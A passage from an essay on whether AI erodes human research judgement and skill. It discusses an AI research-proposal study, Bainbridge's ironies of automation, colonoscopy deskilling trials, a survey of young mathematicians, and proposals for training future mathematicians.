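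Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a broader kind of taste in *IdeaTaste*. They gave AI agents the literature of four fields of computer science up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 research proposals. They then compared the proposals with papers people published in those fields in 2026. They looked at the type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and gave more weight to matches that were rare among human papers.

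The agents' proposals matched the ideas in the human papers only 18 per cent as well as the human papers matched one another. For choice of literature, the figure was 26 per cent. The agents often found the same problems as people but rarely arrived at the same concrete approach.

A low score could mean that the agents had good ideas researchers had overlooked. To check this, Zhong and colleagues asked experts to judge proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. The proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, so most were probably weaker ideas. The experts may favour ideas that are fashionable in their field, but their judgements are still better evidence than the matching score alone.

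The scores also don't simply follow general ability. On machine learning systems, one of the four fields, the older model Llama 4 Scout reached up to 44 per cent of the human level, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, released more than a year later, reached at most 17 per cent. At least four of the six models were small or inexpensive, so the study is weak evidence about the taste of the strongest models.

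A perfect score would mean that the model had predicted what researchers chose to do in 2026. It would not show that they chose well, or oblige anyone to give the model a research budget. All three studies concern the ability to imitate or predict, while Braverman's claim that choosing value belongs to people is about the authority to choose, so no score on these tests could refute it.

Authority can shift in practice without anyone granting it. If a research funder follows a model's ranking every year, the ranking determines what gets funded, even though the funder keeps the formal right to choose. Authority can also pass to whoever runs the model. OpenAI decided which 4,000 problems to try, and its October release then determined what many mathematicians spent the autumn reading. In Proofs and Prompts' *Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?* (2026), an anonymous doctoral student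 says it is frightening how quickly a company can disrupt an academic discipline.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people might lose abilities they still need to operate an automated system. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to a human operator, who then has to watch the system and take over when it fails.

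Monitoring an automated system and taking over when it fails are both hard. Even a motivated person can't watch a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour without their attention slipping. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and more skill than ordinary operation because something has already gone wrong. Operators also learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge warned that the first supervisors of an automated plant would rely on what they had learned by running it manually, and that their successors would not have that experience.

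If a company installed the computer because it decides faster or better than the operator, the operator also can't verify each decision by making it again, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most spending on operator training.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator. A company could do this with planners at little cost. In the earlier ordering example, a planner who ordered 126 units instead of 113 reduced the average profit of 549 by about 8. If planners ordered one item in fifty by hand and always made an error of that size, profit would fall by about 0.03 per cent, not counting the cost of their time.

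Handling ordinary orders, however, would not prepare planners for a closed trade route. A simulator could include one, but as Bainbridge pointed out, nobody can simulate a fault they have not thought of. Practice would teach planners in general how demand, stock and suppliers affect one another, and they could only hope that this knowledge would help with a problem nobody had foreseen.

Losing a skill matters only if someone will need it again. Hardly anyone worries that people can no longer calculate logarithms by hand, because calculators don't fail in ways that require it. If another machine could take over from a failed planning system, a company could also let its planners' skill at handling exceptions fade. But it would still need the ability to set its own aims, unless it was content for somebody else to set them.

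### What happened to endoscopists

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera. A standard measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. Endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after. This fall of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance,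 though the true fall could plausibly be from about 2 to 10 points.

The Hospitalist quotes the researchers as saying that each participant had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and that detection rates fell more at centres where they had started higher. People who had done the work for years are unlikely to have forgotten how within three months. They may instead have become used to waiting for the AI to mark a spot, and searched less carefully when it was off. That would still harm patients, but it might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

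The study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI, so other changes during the same period could explain the result. The centres performed nearly twice as many colonoscopies after AI arrived, and busier doctors may have searched less thoroughly. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London warns against concluding that AI alone caused the fall. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs testing.

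A later Norwegian trial tested more directly whether endoscopists lose skill after using AI, and found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They recorded how often the endoscopists found a polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres.

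| | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced group did better while using AI. When the groups no longer had AI, neither performed clearly differently from how it had at the start, after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The trial can rule out a fall of much more than 5 points for the experienced group, but not a smaller one.

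The two studies may be compatible. The experienced Norwegian endoscopists gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have depended on it. The less experienced ones were still learning, so ordinary progress could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Still, the Norwegian trial followed the same people through every phase and removed the AI altogether, which makes it the better test of whether people keep their skill.

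AI may even help people learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later performed better than those who had trained without it. The study covered only six people, so the difference may reflect who they were more than how they trained. Endoscopists using AI also still move the camera and look at each spot, whereas a student who asks for a proof may receive all of it. These colonoscopy studies provide little evidence about skills that take ten years to build.

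### A survey of early-career mathematicians

The mathematical profession could also lose judgement if people leave before acquiring it. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), three doctoral students at MIT, reported signs of this in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. They had planned a small questionnaire for their own department, as material for a letter about AI, but it spread to nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. In total, 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers answered anonymously, almost all of them before OpenAI's release of 6 October.

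On the main question, about 70 per cent of respondents said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months, and 9 per cent said it had risen (Romero, 2026, *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*). Some 77 per cent felt less motivated to do research, and 10 per cent felt more motivated. According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career*, 76 per cent of those who answered a question about permanent jobs expected AI to make such jobs harder to get. Because of AI, 81 per cent had considered changing their plans, but only 8 per cent had decided to do so.

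The survey measures changes in intentions, so it can't show how many people will leave. Someone whose chance of staying fell from 90 to 85 per cent gives the same answer as someone whose chance fell from 90 to 10. People upset by AI may also have been keener to respond, and the researchers say the sample is not representative. To measure departures, they would have to follow the same people for several years and compare the share who left with the share in earlier groups, since some young mathematicians have always moved to other careers.

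The comments are more informative about how judgement might be lost. DeepTech reports that some students who took a difficulty to their supervisor were told to ask an AI, while others were given AI-generated proofs to check by professors. These are individual accounts, and nobody knows how common such experiences are. But a student learns little about choosing an approach to a problem if the supervisor stops discussing that choice, or if the student is given a finished proof.

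More than half of the respondents said they would rather leave than only digest and explain proofs by AI. Their most common reasons for choosing mathematics were to understand a field deeply and to create or appreciate beauty, while solving problems came third. One respondent explained why these answers are consistent by comparing an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks, where every plank is sound but someone who has never touched the rock in the valley doesn't know why the bridge has to be there.

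### Training people who will prove few theorems

The anonymous doctoral student makes the same point about training. Established mathematicians can use AI well because they can tell which ideas are promising, and the student thinks they learned this by struggling with hard problems for years. Nobody has explained how the next generation will acquire the same judgement if AI does that work for them. This is very close to Bainbridge's worry about the second generation of operators.

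Etingof and Gerovitch expect problem-solving to become a smaller part of mathematicians' professional output, but they want students to keep struggling with problems as an exercise, with AI offering hints and clarifying examples instead of solutions. Oral examinations would supplement supervised written tests. Graduate students would specialise later and spend more time in seminars and at the blackboard. A thesis would no longer need to contain the first proof of a result and could instead contribute a new question, a method or a synthesis of existing work.

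They also describe a small research group in which students would use AI together. The students first discuss a problem among themselves and take notes. The faculty member then gives the notes to an AI and asks for a response, and each student studies and checks a different part of it. The group writes up the resulting ideas in a shared document and keeps revising it. Since the students think before they see the AI's answer, they have ideas of their own to compare with it. Etingof (2026) similarly says that individual students should keep up with the mathematics in anything they discuss with AI.

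These proposals address the loss of practice fairly well, but they do less about motivation. Students used to spend months on a lemma because nobody else would prove it. That is harder to justify if a model can prove it in an afternoon and rivals for the same jobs use the model. The anonymous student doubts that preserving independent problem-solving in graduate school would be enough. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) argues that nobody would stay in mathematics without finding the process satisfying. Chess players still train for years although engines beat them, but they train to beat other people, and mathematicians would need a comparable reason.

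Money is another difficulty. Some survey respondents doubted that anyone would pay large numbers of young researchers to explain machine proofs, especially since AI may soon do that too. One suggested that a university would compare the $40,000 annual cost of a postdoctoral researcher with $2,000 worth of AI for a professor. Etingof and Gerovitch answer that society should maintain mathematical expertise as it maintains fire departments, because nobody can create it quickly in an emergency. This is a good reason to pay for some experts, but the public already knows that fires happen, and mathematicians would have to persuade it that an emergency requiring human mathematicians could occur.

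Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut replies to the student in *A Response to “Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?”*, which Proofs and Prompts published in 2026. Lozano-Robledo accepts the student's concerns but thinks that trying to preserve the old arrangements only delays the inevitable. Since nobody is in charge of mathematics, Lozano-Robledo argues, young people who dislike its direction should stay and help change it. This puts the most responsibility on people without secure positions, though Lozano-Robledo also says that those who have them have a duty to protect those who don't.

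None of these proposals has much evidence behind it yet. A group of universities could gather some by randomly assigning willing students to spend a year either working unaided on problems that AI has already solved or working in a research group like the one Etingof and Gerovitch describe. Both groups would then review research plans written by AI, some of which experts had altered to include a hopeless approach or a pointless goal. If the students who had worked unaided caught more of these flaws, proving theorems would have taught them something that supervising a machine did not. If both groups did equally well, mathematicians could delegate more of the proving without losing their judgement.
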